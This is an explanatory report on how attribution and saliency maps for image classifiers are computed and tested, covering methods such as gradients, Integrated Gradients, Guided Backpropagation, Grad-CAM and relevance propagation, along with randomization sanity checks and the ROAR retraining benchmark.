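# Testing whether attribution maps highlight features a neural network uses

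## What attribution maps are and how a highlighted feature can be one the network does not use

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its supposed importance to a neural network's output. The scores for one input form an attribution map. When the input is a photograph, researchers usually draw the scores as a second picture, called a saliency map, that is brighter where the scores are higher. Researchers often use attribution maps to check whether a network's output depends on acceptable features of the input. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a flaw that a saliency map could reveal by highlighting the snow.

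An attribution map is computed with a formula, and several popular formulas can highlight parts of an image that the network uses little or not at all. Researchers have therefore built tests for the maps. These tests measure different things, so a map can pass one and fail another.

### Classifiers, weights and class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For an input $x$, it returns one number for each class $c$, called the class score and written $S_c(x)$. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, but attribution methods tend to work on the raw scores. One reason, given by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, is that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other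 classes fall.

Between the picture and the scores lie layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants (biases) and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. With three layers, and $\phi$ for the ReLU, the whole network is

$$f(x) = W^3\,\phi\big(W^2\,\phi(W^1x + b^1) + b^2\big) + b^3$$

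Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional, which means they have layers that slide small grids of weights across the whole picture, applying the same operations everywhere.

The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the correct labels. The most common source of pictures is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). After training, the weights stay fixed and hold what the network has learned. Replacing them with random numbers erases that learning but keeps the architecture (the layout of the layers).

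### How the methods compute their scores

The oldest of the methods in this report starts from a case where the answer is easy. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of $w_i$ would show how strongly pixel $i$ affects it. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one picture a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the slopes of the score. Simonyan and colleagues took these slopes as the map. The **gradient** method is

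$$E_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The slope at pixel $i$ measures how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. For colour pictures, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three channels. Backpropagation, which computes slopes layer by layer from the output to the input, produces the whole map in one backward pass.

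The gradient method can miss an input that the network uses. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns the input zero attribution, although only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

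**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$E_i(x) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a weighted sum, it is exactly the pixel's contribution, $w_i x_i$. But the product is zero whenever the slope is zero, so it still returns zero in the example above.

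Sundararajan and colleagues' own answer was **Integrated Gradients**. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It then averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the picture and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$E_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

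In the one-input network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the output at the picture and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

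**Guided Backpropagation** alters the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted cleaner pictures of what excites a unit deep in a network. Write $R^{l+1}$ for the signal that arrives at a ReLU on the way back and $f^l$ for the ReLU's output on the way forward. The rule is

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

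where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation applies only the condition on $f^l$. The extra condition throws away every negative signal, which makes the map sharp, and also means, as Springenberg and colleagues noted themselves, that the result is no longer a true gradient.

**Grad-CAM** works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, $A^1, A^2, \ldots$, each recording where some pattern occurs in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the slope of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the grid a weight, and then add up the weighted grids and keep the positive part:

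$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map shows which regions of an image support a class. Its resolution is low, with 14 by 14 cells in VGG, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas the Guided Backpropagation maps for the two classes looked nearly identical.

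**Layer-wise relevance propagation** treats the class score as a sum to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output unit a relevance equal to the score and pass it down layer by layer, each unit $k$ dividing its relevance $R_k$ among the units below it in proportion to what they fed into it:

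$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to unit $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) gives its formula and remarks that the procedure uses no gradients. Ancona and colleagues showed that the ε-rule nevertheless gives the same map as gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) relies on this result.

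The remaining methods are wrappers around the ones above. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the slopes jump about when one adds noise too faint for a person to see, even while the predicted class stays the same. They suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from these meaningless jumps. **SmoothGrad** therefore makes $n$ noisy copies of the picture, computes a map $E$ for each, and averages them:

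$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

**SmoothGrad-Squared** squares each score before averaging, so that positive and negative scores no longer cancel:

$$E_{\mathrm{SG\text{-}SQ}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j)^2$$

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as an unpublished variant that nonetheless was the default in SmoothGrad's public code. **VarGrad**, which appears in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), takes the variance of the noisy scores and so highlights pixels whose score is unstable:

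$$E_{\mathrm{VG}}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_j\big[E(x + g_j)\big]$$

An average of squares is the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. A pixel whose slope varies between strongly positive and strongly negative scores near zero in SmoothGrad and high in the other two.

### A picture-maker that consults no network

The Sobel filter detects edges in a picture. It slides a fixed grid of whole numbers over the picture and returns a large value wherever brightness changes abruptly, so its output looks like a line drawing. The filter is not trained and has no access to any classifier.

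Adebayo and colleagues compared such edge drawings with saliency maps of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and found the resemblance striking. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and its relatives were the closest matches. A viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" will readily take an edge drawing of a bird for an explanation of that answer. Hooker and colleagues used the same edge filter and a random choice of pixels as controls in their experiments, reasoning that a method with access to the network should do better than two without it.

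### Three questions inside the word "important"

To call a highlighted feature important is to answer at least one of three separate questions, and usually nobody says which.

An attribution map should depend on what the network learned, though this is a test of the method more than of the highlighted feature. An edge drawing of a photograph fails the test. It is the same for a good classifier, a poor one and one with random weights, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Dependence on the weights is a minimum requirement, and a weak one. If an accurate map is flipped left to right, it still changes whenever the weights change, but it highlights the wrong half of the picture.

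In this report, a network uses a feature for a prediction if changing the feature, with the trained network held fixed, changes that prediction. Use is therefore defined by intervention, and an attribution score does not automatically measure the effect of one. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate attribution from causal effect and warn that most methods measure the effect of an intervention only under assumptions that users rarely state. The result also depends on the kind of change. In the one-input network above, lowering the input from 2 to 1.9 does nothing, while lowering it to 0 removes the whole output. Painting a second dog onto a lawn will raise the score for "dog" without showing that the lawn mattered before. The change should remove the feature and put nothing informative in its place, which is difficult. In a real network,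 nearly every pixel has some slight effect, so in practice the question is whether the pixels that are bright in the map affect the output more than the dark ones do.

A feature is informative if it carries information about the label that some network could learn. This is a property of the data, so one can check it without training a network, for example by counting how often snow appears with wolves in a collection of photographs. An informative feature need not be a good reason for the label, and snow is not a good reason to label an animal a wolf.

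The last two questions can have different answers. A network can use an uninformative feature, such as an accidental speck by which it has memorised one training photograph, and it can ignore an informative one. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a car classifier whose training photographs contain two features that predict the label "car", the body of the car and the highway behind it. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and does not prevent the network from relying on the highway alone. A model may also be unable to use an informative feature. Hooker and colleagues mention that a linear model cannot exploit a feature whose relation to the label is not linear, however much information it holds.

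### Three ways a highlight can mislead

An attribution map can highlight a feature the network does not use because the map reflects the picture or the architecture. In a photograph of a small bird on a bare branch against clear sky, a saliency map that traces the bird's outline looks convincing. But the outline is also where the contrast is sharpest, so an edge filter traces it too. Methods that multiply by the input clearly carry this risk. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the final map even where the gradient has none. Conversely, if black is stored as zero, gradient times input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

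The architecture can produce outlines without any such multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, one 3-by-3 grid of weights followed by a ReLU and a sum. The slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. Across a uniform patch of sky they are all in the same state, so the slope is constant, but at the edge of a wing some are on and some are off, so the slope stands out. This can happen even if the weights have learned nothing about birds. They offer this only as a possible account of deeper networks, and stacking layers may well complicate it.

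An attribution map can highlight an informative feature that the network ignored. Suppose a car classifier relies on the highway, but the map highlights the car. This error is dangerous because the map looks correct. A person takes it as evidence that the classifier recognises cars, and then the classifier fails on a car parked in a field.

An attribution map can highlight a feature the network does not use because the map is too coarse. Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid, stretched over a photograph 224 pixels wide, has cells 16 pixels across, and a cell that straddles a tyre and the asphalt brightens both. Other errors come from the rules for dividing credit among inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that some rules of layer-wise relevance propagation can assign relevance to an input that does not affect the output. For example, a network could have two inputs, $x$ and $y$, both equal to 1, and compute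 $x - x + y$ with three hidden units, two that copy $x$ and one that copies $y$. The output is 1, and changing $x$ never alters it. Bach and colleagues' formula gives the hidden units relevances of 1, −1 and 1, so $x$ correctly receives $1 - 1 = 0$. The γ-rule boosts positive contributions. If it doubles them, the contributions become 2, −1 and 2, which total 3, so the relevances are 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3. Then $x$ receives 1/3, half as much as $y$, even though only $y$ affects the output. The relevances still add up to the output, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

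**A map can highlight a feature that the network uses only on other images.** For example, a classifier is trained on family snapshots to tell whether a dog or a cat is in the garden. The animal is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Given a snapshot with a dog on the right, the map highlights both the dog and the empty grass on the left. The network has learned to respond to animals on the left because many other snapshots show them there, but the grass did not decide the answer for this snapshot.

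Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage. They demonstrated it on BlockMNIST, a dataset they built so that they would know which part of each image was informative. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other holds a square with two diagonals that is the same in every image. The gradient maps of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute the highlighting of the square to other images in the dataset that have the digit in that position. Gradients are prone to this error because they measure the response to any tiny change, including one that would begin to draw a digit where there is none.

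Leakage is hard to detect because the map is wrong only about the image being explained. The map still depends on what the network learned, and the highlighted location contains the informative feature in a large share of the dataset.

### Why there is no answer key

A direct check would compare the map with a list of the features that the network used, but no such list exists for ordinary networks and photographs. Hooker and colleagues remark that if it did, nobody would need to estimate importance. Wang and colleagues point out that a picture with $d$ features requires $d$ scores, but the network gives only one prediction, which is compatible with infinitely many sets of scores.

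Human judgement of what a map should highlight is a poor test of whether the network uses the highlighted features. One common evaluation draws a box around the object and measures how much of the map falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction, and give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where their own method highlighted pixels of the leaf. When the wolf classifier's map highlights snow, either the classifier relies on snow or the attribution method is wrong, and we can't tell which from the map alone. If the classifier does rely on snow, an evaluation that draws a box around the wolf would give an accurate map a poor score.

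Using several methods and trusting the majority does not help either, because the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey's survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Each method depends on some choice, such as the baseline or the rule for dividing credit among features, and these choices cause part of the disagreement.

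Sundararajan and colleagues responded by proposing axioms, properties that any sound method should have. Under one axiom, every input on which the network's function does not depend must get a score of zero. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, which rules out errors like the 1/3 in the calculation above. The axiom is less useful for photographs, where hardly any pixel has exactly zero effect and the doubt is about how the other pixels should be ranked. Wang and colleagues endorse such axioms but caution that satisfying them may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

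Researchers therefore use indirect tests. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the parameter randomization test and the label randomization test, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomized or when the network is trained on random labels. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to replace older deletion tests, which measure importance on the original network without retraining it. Researchers have also planted features in the data, as Shah and colleagues did with their digits, so that they know in advance which features a map should highlight.

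## The view that a map must change when learning is undone

Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the network or its training data that don't affect the map. Some are harmless. For example, renumbering the units in a hidden layer and moving their weights with them doesn't change what the network computes, so the map should stay the same. But if a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it holds no information about what the network learned, and it can't help someone debugging a classifier find out what training did. Adebayo and colleagues based their case for randomization tests on this point.

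The argument is strong because it requires few assumptions. Researchers can compare one map with another without knowing which features the network uses or where in the picture a map ought to be bright. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a researcher assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on them, and gets the same maps as from a network trained on the real diagnoses. Then the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis, since the random labels contained no such relation. Statisticians reason the same way when they scramble one part of their data and check whether a result still holds.

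### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The parameter randomization test has two forms. In cascading randomization, the researcher computes the trained network's map for a picture, then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and computes the map again for the same picture. The researcher repeats this for each lower layer in turn, leaving the layers above random, until the network retains nothing it learned. A map that explains a class score should change at the first step, because the top layer's weights determine how the network turns its last hidden layer into scores.

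The other form of the test randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights. Any change in the map then comes from randomizing that layer, so the researcher can see whether a method depends on the early layers, the late ones or both.

In the label randomization test, researchers shuffle the training pictures' labels, so a boot may be labeled "shirt", and train a new network of the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test pictures.

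Randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned, including general-purpose filters it might learn from almost any set of pictures. A network trained on shuffled labels may still have such filters, but it has learned no true connection between pictures and classes. A method's maps could therefore change when the filters are lost but look similar for true and shuffled labels. One conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper was not fully convinced by the label test, because the features that help a network classify a picture might also help it memorize one. Some resemblance between the maps would then be legitimate, although the reviewer also hoped to see a difference.

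For their 2018 ImageNet experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used a widely distributed version of Inception v3, whose top five predictions included the correct class 93.9% of the time. They randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also trained small convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached 99.2% test accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7%. The label test covered only the small networks, so its results are weaker evidence about large classifiers of photographs.

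### How to measure whether a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. The result is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. The signed version uses the scores as they are, so a pixel that counts heavily against the class ranks near the bottom. The absolute version drops the minus signs before sorting, so the same pixel ranks near the top.

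The choice between absolute and signed rank correlation can decide the outcome. Suppose randomization keeps the size of every score but flips each score's sign with probability 1/2. The absolute rank correlation remains 1, while the signed one is 0 on average.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window, here five pixels wide, over two pictures and measures how closely brightness, contrast and pattern agree within it. The fourth measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within a cell, and correlates these records, called histograms of gradients (HOGs), between the two maps. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the map, not slopes of a class score. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOGs only for ImageNet, since both measures suit natural images.

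They also applied the measures to unrelated maps. When they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. The highest value in these tests was 0.078, from the HOGs of two maps of uniform noise. A similarity of several tenths after randomization therefore means that a good part of the original map remains.

### Which maps changed

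Gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed. They changed drastically once the top layer was randomized and stayed different as the cascade continued. Guided Backpropagation maps failed, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to obtain finer detail.

Adebayo and colleagues at first overstated this failure, reporting that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, whichever layers they randomized. A reviewer had already asked whether the implementation was correct, because the two methods' maps looked identical even in corners where Grad-CAM was zero and its product with Guided Backpropagation should have been zero too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later obtained different maps in *When Explanations Lie* and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps the same even when the early layers were random. In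 a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues state that Guided Backpropagation is invariant to the weights of the higher layers but not to all weights. Randomizing the lower layers distorts the map, though it still looks much like the input image even when every weight is random.

The corrected finding is narrower but still damaging, because a map that is the same whether the top layers are trained or random cannot explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

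In a medical example from the 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that estimates a child's age in months from a bone X-ray, trained on radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They made one Guided Backpropagation map with the trained weights and another with completely random weights, and could hardly tell the two apart. A doctor who saw either map might well take the bright bones for the evidence behind the estimate. The correction does not mention this example. Because the early layers were random here too, the paper may overstate how similar the maps were, but the correction reports that a map from a fully random network can still resemble its input.

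In the Inception v3 cascade, Adebayo and colleagues could still see a junco in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks had become random. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOGs also showed that the maps still resembled the originals. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps kept roughly the same bright regions but no longer showed whether each pixel counted for or against the class.

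This happens because both methods multiply slopes by the input or, for Integrated Gradients, by its difference from the baseline. The picture therefore affects the size of each score, and a random slope gives the score a random sign. Adebayo and colleagues tested this without a network by multiplying ImageNet photographs by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The two products were similar because the photograph dominated both. They concluded that such methods "could conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look like noise, as they often do.

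Whether Integrated Gradients passes thus depends on how people read its maps. The signs of the attributions carry information that is lost when the learned weights are randomized. But maps are often drawn with absolute values, and someone looking at one of these may not notice that the network is now random.

Shuffling the labels divided the methods in much the same way. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, although the network had learned no true connection between the digit's shape and its label. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed but the digit stayed visible. This effect was especially strong on MNIST, where background pixels are exactly zero and so receive scores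 of zero. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

### Two networks small enough to work out by hand

Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this pattern with a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. Its slope at pixel $i$ is $w_i for every picture, so the gradient map is the list of weights. SmoothGrad averages identical copies of that list, so it returns the same map. When the weights are random, both maps are white noise, so both methods pass the test.

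For Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$, the slope is also $w_i$ at every point on the line from the baseline to the picture, so

$$E_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 w_i\, d\alpha = (x_i - x_i')\,w_i$$

The 2018 paper mistakenly puts $w_i\alpha$ inside the integral, which halves this value. With weights 2 and 1, inputs 3 and 1, and a baseline of zero, the output is 7. The formula above gives scores of 6 and 1, which add up to 7 as completeness requires, but the halved scores add up to only 3.5. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the look of the map.

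When a network's weights are random, Integrated Gradients returns the input picture (measured from the baseline) multiplied by noise. The outline of a bird can remain visible in the result, as it did with Inception v3. In a linear model, these scores are each pixel's exact contribution to the output, so a map's resemblance to the input is not an error in itself.

The second model is the network with one convolutional layer, whose slopes trace edges. Its output is the sum of ReLUs over all positions, $l(x) = \sum_{i,j}\phi\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$, where $w$ is a 3-by-3 filter and $w * x$ is the result of sliding it over the picture. Each pixel away from the border enters nine of these terms, each time multiplied by a different one of the nine weights. A term contributes to the slope only if its ReLU is on. With $a_{ij} = 1$ for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, the gradient is

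$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

The slope at a pixel is therefore a sum of some of the nine weights.

A row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right shows how this produces an edge. At each position, the filter takes twice the left neighbour, adds the pixel itself, and subtracts twice the right neighbour. In the flat stretches its output is 1 or 5, so the ReLUs are on and every pixel has the slope $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. At the two positions beside the step, the output is −7 and −3, so the ReLUs there are off. This changes the slopes of the four pixels nearest the step to −1, −2, 2 and 3. The map therefore marks the step even though the weights are arbitrary and untrained.

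A reviewer objected that a one-layer convolutional network is more or less an edge detector, so edges in its map may be correct. The objection seems fair, because the example shows that edges in a map can come from the architecture, but not that they are wrong. The example also doesn't explain why the plain gradient passed the test on Inception v3 while Guided Backpropagation failed.

### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the picture

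Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) give that explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They had noticed that for a photograph of a tabby cat, the Guided Backpropagation map of VGG-16 was almost the same whichever of the 1,000 classes they computed it for, while the gradient map changed greatly.

Their simplest case has one convolutional layer with many random filters $w^{(i)}$, followed by ReLUs and a top layer with random weights $V_i$. The filters are small, so each one sees only a patch $y$ of the picture. For one patch, the backward pass returns

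$$\sum_i h(V_i)\;\mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)}\cdot y > 0\big]\;w^{(i)}$$

where $h(V) = V$ for the gradient method and $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$ for Guided Backpropagation.

The condition in the middle keeps only the filters that respond to the patch, which are those within 90 degrees of it. A random filter can point in any direction, but the average of all the filters within 90 degrees of the patch points straight at the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters up with weights that are never negative, so it returns a copy of the patch. Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the input picture. The gradient method also includes the negative $V_i$, which are as common as the positive ones, so the filters cancel and leave random noise.

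This result also limits what the one-layer example can show about gradient maps. In that example, every ReLU enters the output with a weight of +1, so their contributions to the gradient don't cancel. With many filters and top-layer weights of random sign, the gradient map shows noise instead of edges.

The copying depends on small filters. The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch, and Nie and colleagues estimate that for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand filters suffice for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole picture as input, so the number of units needed is enormous. A random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse Guided Backpropagation picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters, even with the picture reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

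Training changes the weights of the filters, so the theorem does not apply directly to trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers still pass on a partial copy of the picture. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more. In VGG-16, the weights going into different units of the first fully connected layer had very similar distributions, so they infer that all these units pass back nearly the same map. If so, the top layers only mix near-identical maps, and the chosen class hardly affects the result.

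They checked this by combining trained and random layers. When the convolutional layers were trained, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers on top were trained or random. When only the first convolutional layer was random, the map turned blurry. Nie and colleagues had therefore already found the dependence on early layers that Adebayo and colleagues later acknowledged in their correction. In another experiment, they slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same and still showed a panda.

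### How layer-wise relevance propagation loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found that the problem extends well beyond Guided Backpropagation. They tested methods that replace ordinary backpropagation with a rule of their own, and most were insensitive to the later layers. Among them were popular forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. One common rule, the $z^+$-rule, passes relevance down only along positive contributions:

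$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{[a_i w_{ik}]^+}{\sum_h [a_h w_{hk}]^+}\,R_k$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ sets negative numbers to zero. For a given picture, each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares, none of them negative. The whole map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the top.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and the second passes on 40% and 60%. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split one layer down is 70 to 30. If it starts at the second, the split is 40 to 60. Two layers further down, the splits are about 58 to 42 and 56 to 44, and after five layers they differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the two starting points were different classes, their maps would be nearly the same after a few layers.

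Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. If a sequence of matrices without negative entries approaches a limit, and no column of the limit is zero or at right angles to another, their product converges to a matrix of rank one, $C = c\,\gamma^T$. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector $v$ gives

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

which is always the same vector $c$ times a number. The later layers can then change only the overall strength or sign of the map, and not its pattern. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, each further matrix mixes them with non-negative weights and so stays within the cone, and the cone narrows towards a single line.

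Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence gets. They started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured the angle between the results at each layer. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two ImageNet networks, nearly all the modified methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. On a network of only six layers, the $z^+$-rule came within a millionth of 1. The rule's VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", computed on a single photograph, were practically identical.

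Two methods did not converge. One was the original form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which in these networks amounts to gradient times input. The other was DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix on the way. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, it converged too. They changed nothing else in the method, so this is good evidence that the loss of negative relevance causes the failure.

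The matrix argument does not apply to Guided Backpropagation, because its weight matrices contain negative numbers and its backward pass is not linear. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single theory for both cases, based on how the backward signals align with the input. According to this theory, randomizing weights changes the map only if it destroys the alignment.

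### What Adebayo and colleagues claimed

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that fails is unsuitable for tasks that depend on what the network learned or on how inputs relate to labels, such as debugging a network or finding outliers in its training data. But a map that depends only on the picture and the architecture may still reveal something about the architecture, and they would allow its use where that is enough. Sixt and colleagues similarly say that low-level features can be sufficient for brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain no competing evidence for a map to separate. Adebayo and colleagues call their paper a stepping stone "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Some researchers dispute even the negative conclusion. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that the choice of classification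 tasks confounds the experiments.

In slides for a later talk, Adebayo and colleagues state that these checks "don't tell if a method is good, just if it is invariant", and they leave open how to choose among the methods that pass. A map can also change without improving much. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation uses the original rule in the top layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. Its maps on VGG-16 changed with the weights, but Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers could only brighten or darken whole regions, while the details within each region stayed fixed.

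Researchers still use the cascade, and some conclude more from a pass than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, and reports low absolute rank correlations between the maps before and after randomization. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But the low correlations show only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps flipped left to right would also pass.

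## The view that important features are those a retrained network misses

A map flipped left to right passes the randomization tests, but it would fail a test that removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much worse the network performs. If a map of a bird photograph marks the pixels that identify the bird, painting over them should make the bird hard for the network to recognise, while painting over the mirror-image pixels, which show mostly sky, should have little effect.

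Researchers ran deletion tests for years before ROAR. They replaced the highest-scored pixels with a constant colour, ran the altered pictures through the trained network and recorded how fast its accuracy fell. They took a steep fall as evidence in the map's favour. Hooker and colleagues rejected that inference because a fall has two possible causes. The deletion may have removed information the network needed, or it may have made the picture so unlike the training photographs that the network failed for that reason alone. ROAR is meant to separate these causes by training a new network on the altered pictures.

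### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous without retraining

A person sees a grey pixel as a blank. A network trained only on intact photographs has had no chance to learn this, and grey specks may act on it as evidence for some class. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement colour is uninformative only if it occurs in the network's training data and has no relation to the label. Retraining on the altered pictures meets the first condition. (The second can still fail, because the shape of the deleted area may give away the class.)

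In their 2018 experiment on ImageNet, they replaced 90% of the pixels in each photograph, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 equally common classes. A network trained from scratch on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points lost. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it in that form.

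Subtracting the damage done by random deletion would fix the faster test, which skips retraining, only if every map's deletions made the pictures equally different from the training pictures. That is unlikely, because some maps lead to deletions scattered over the whole picture and others to the removal of a single region.

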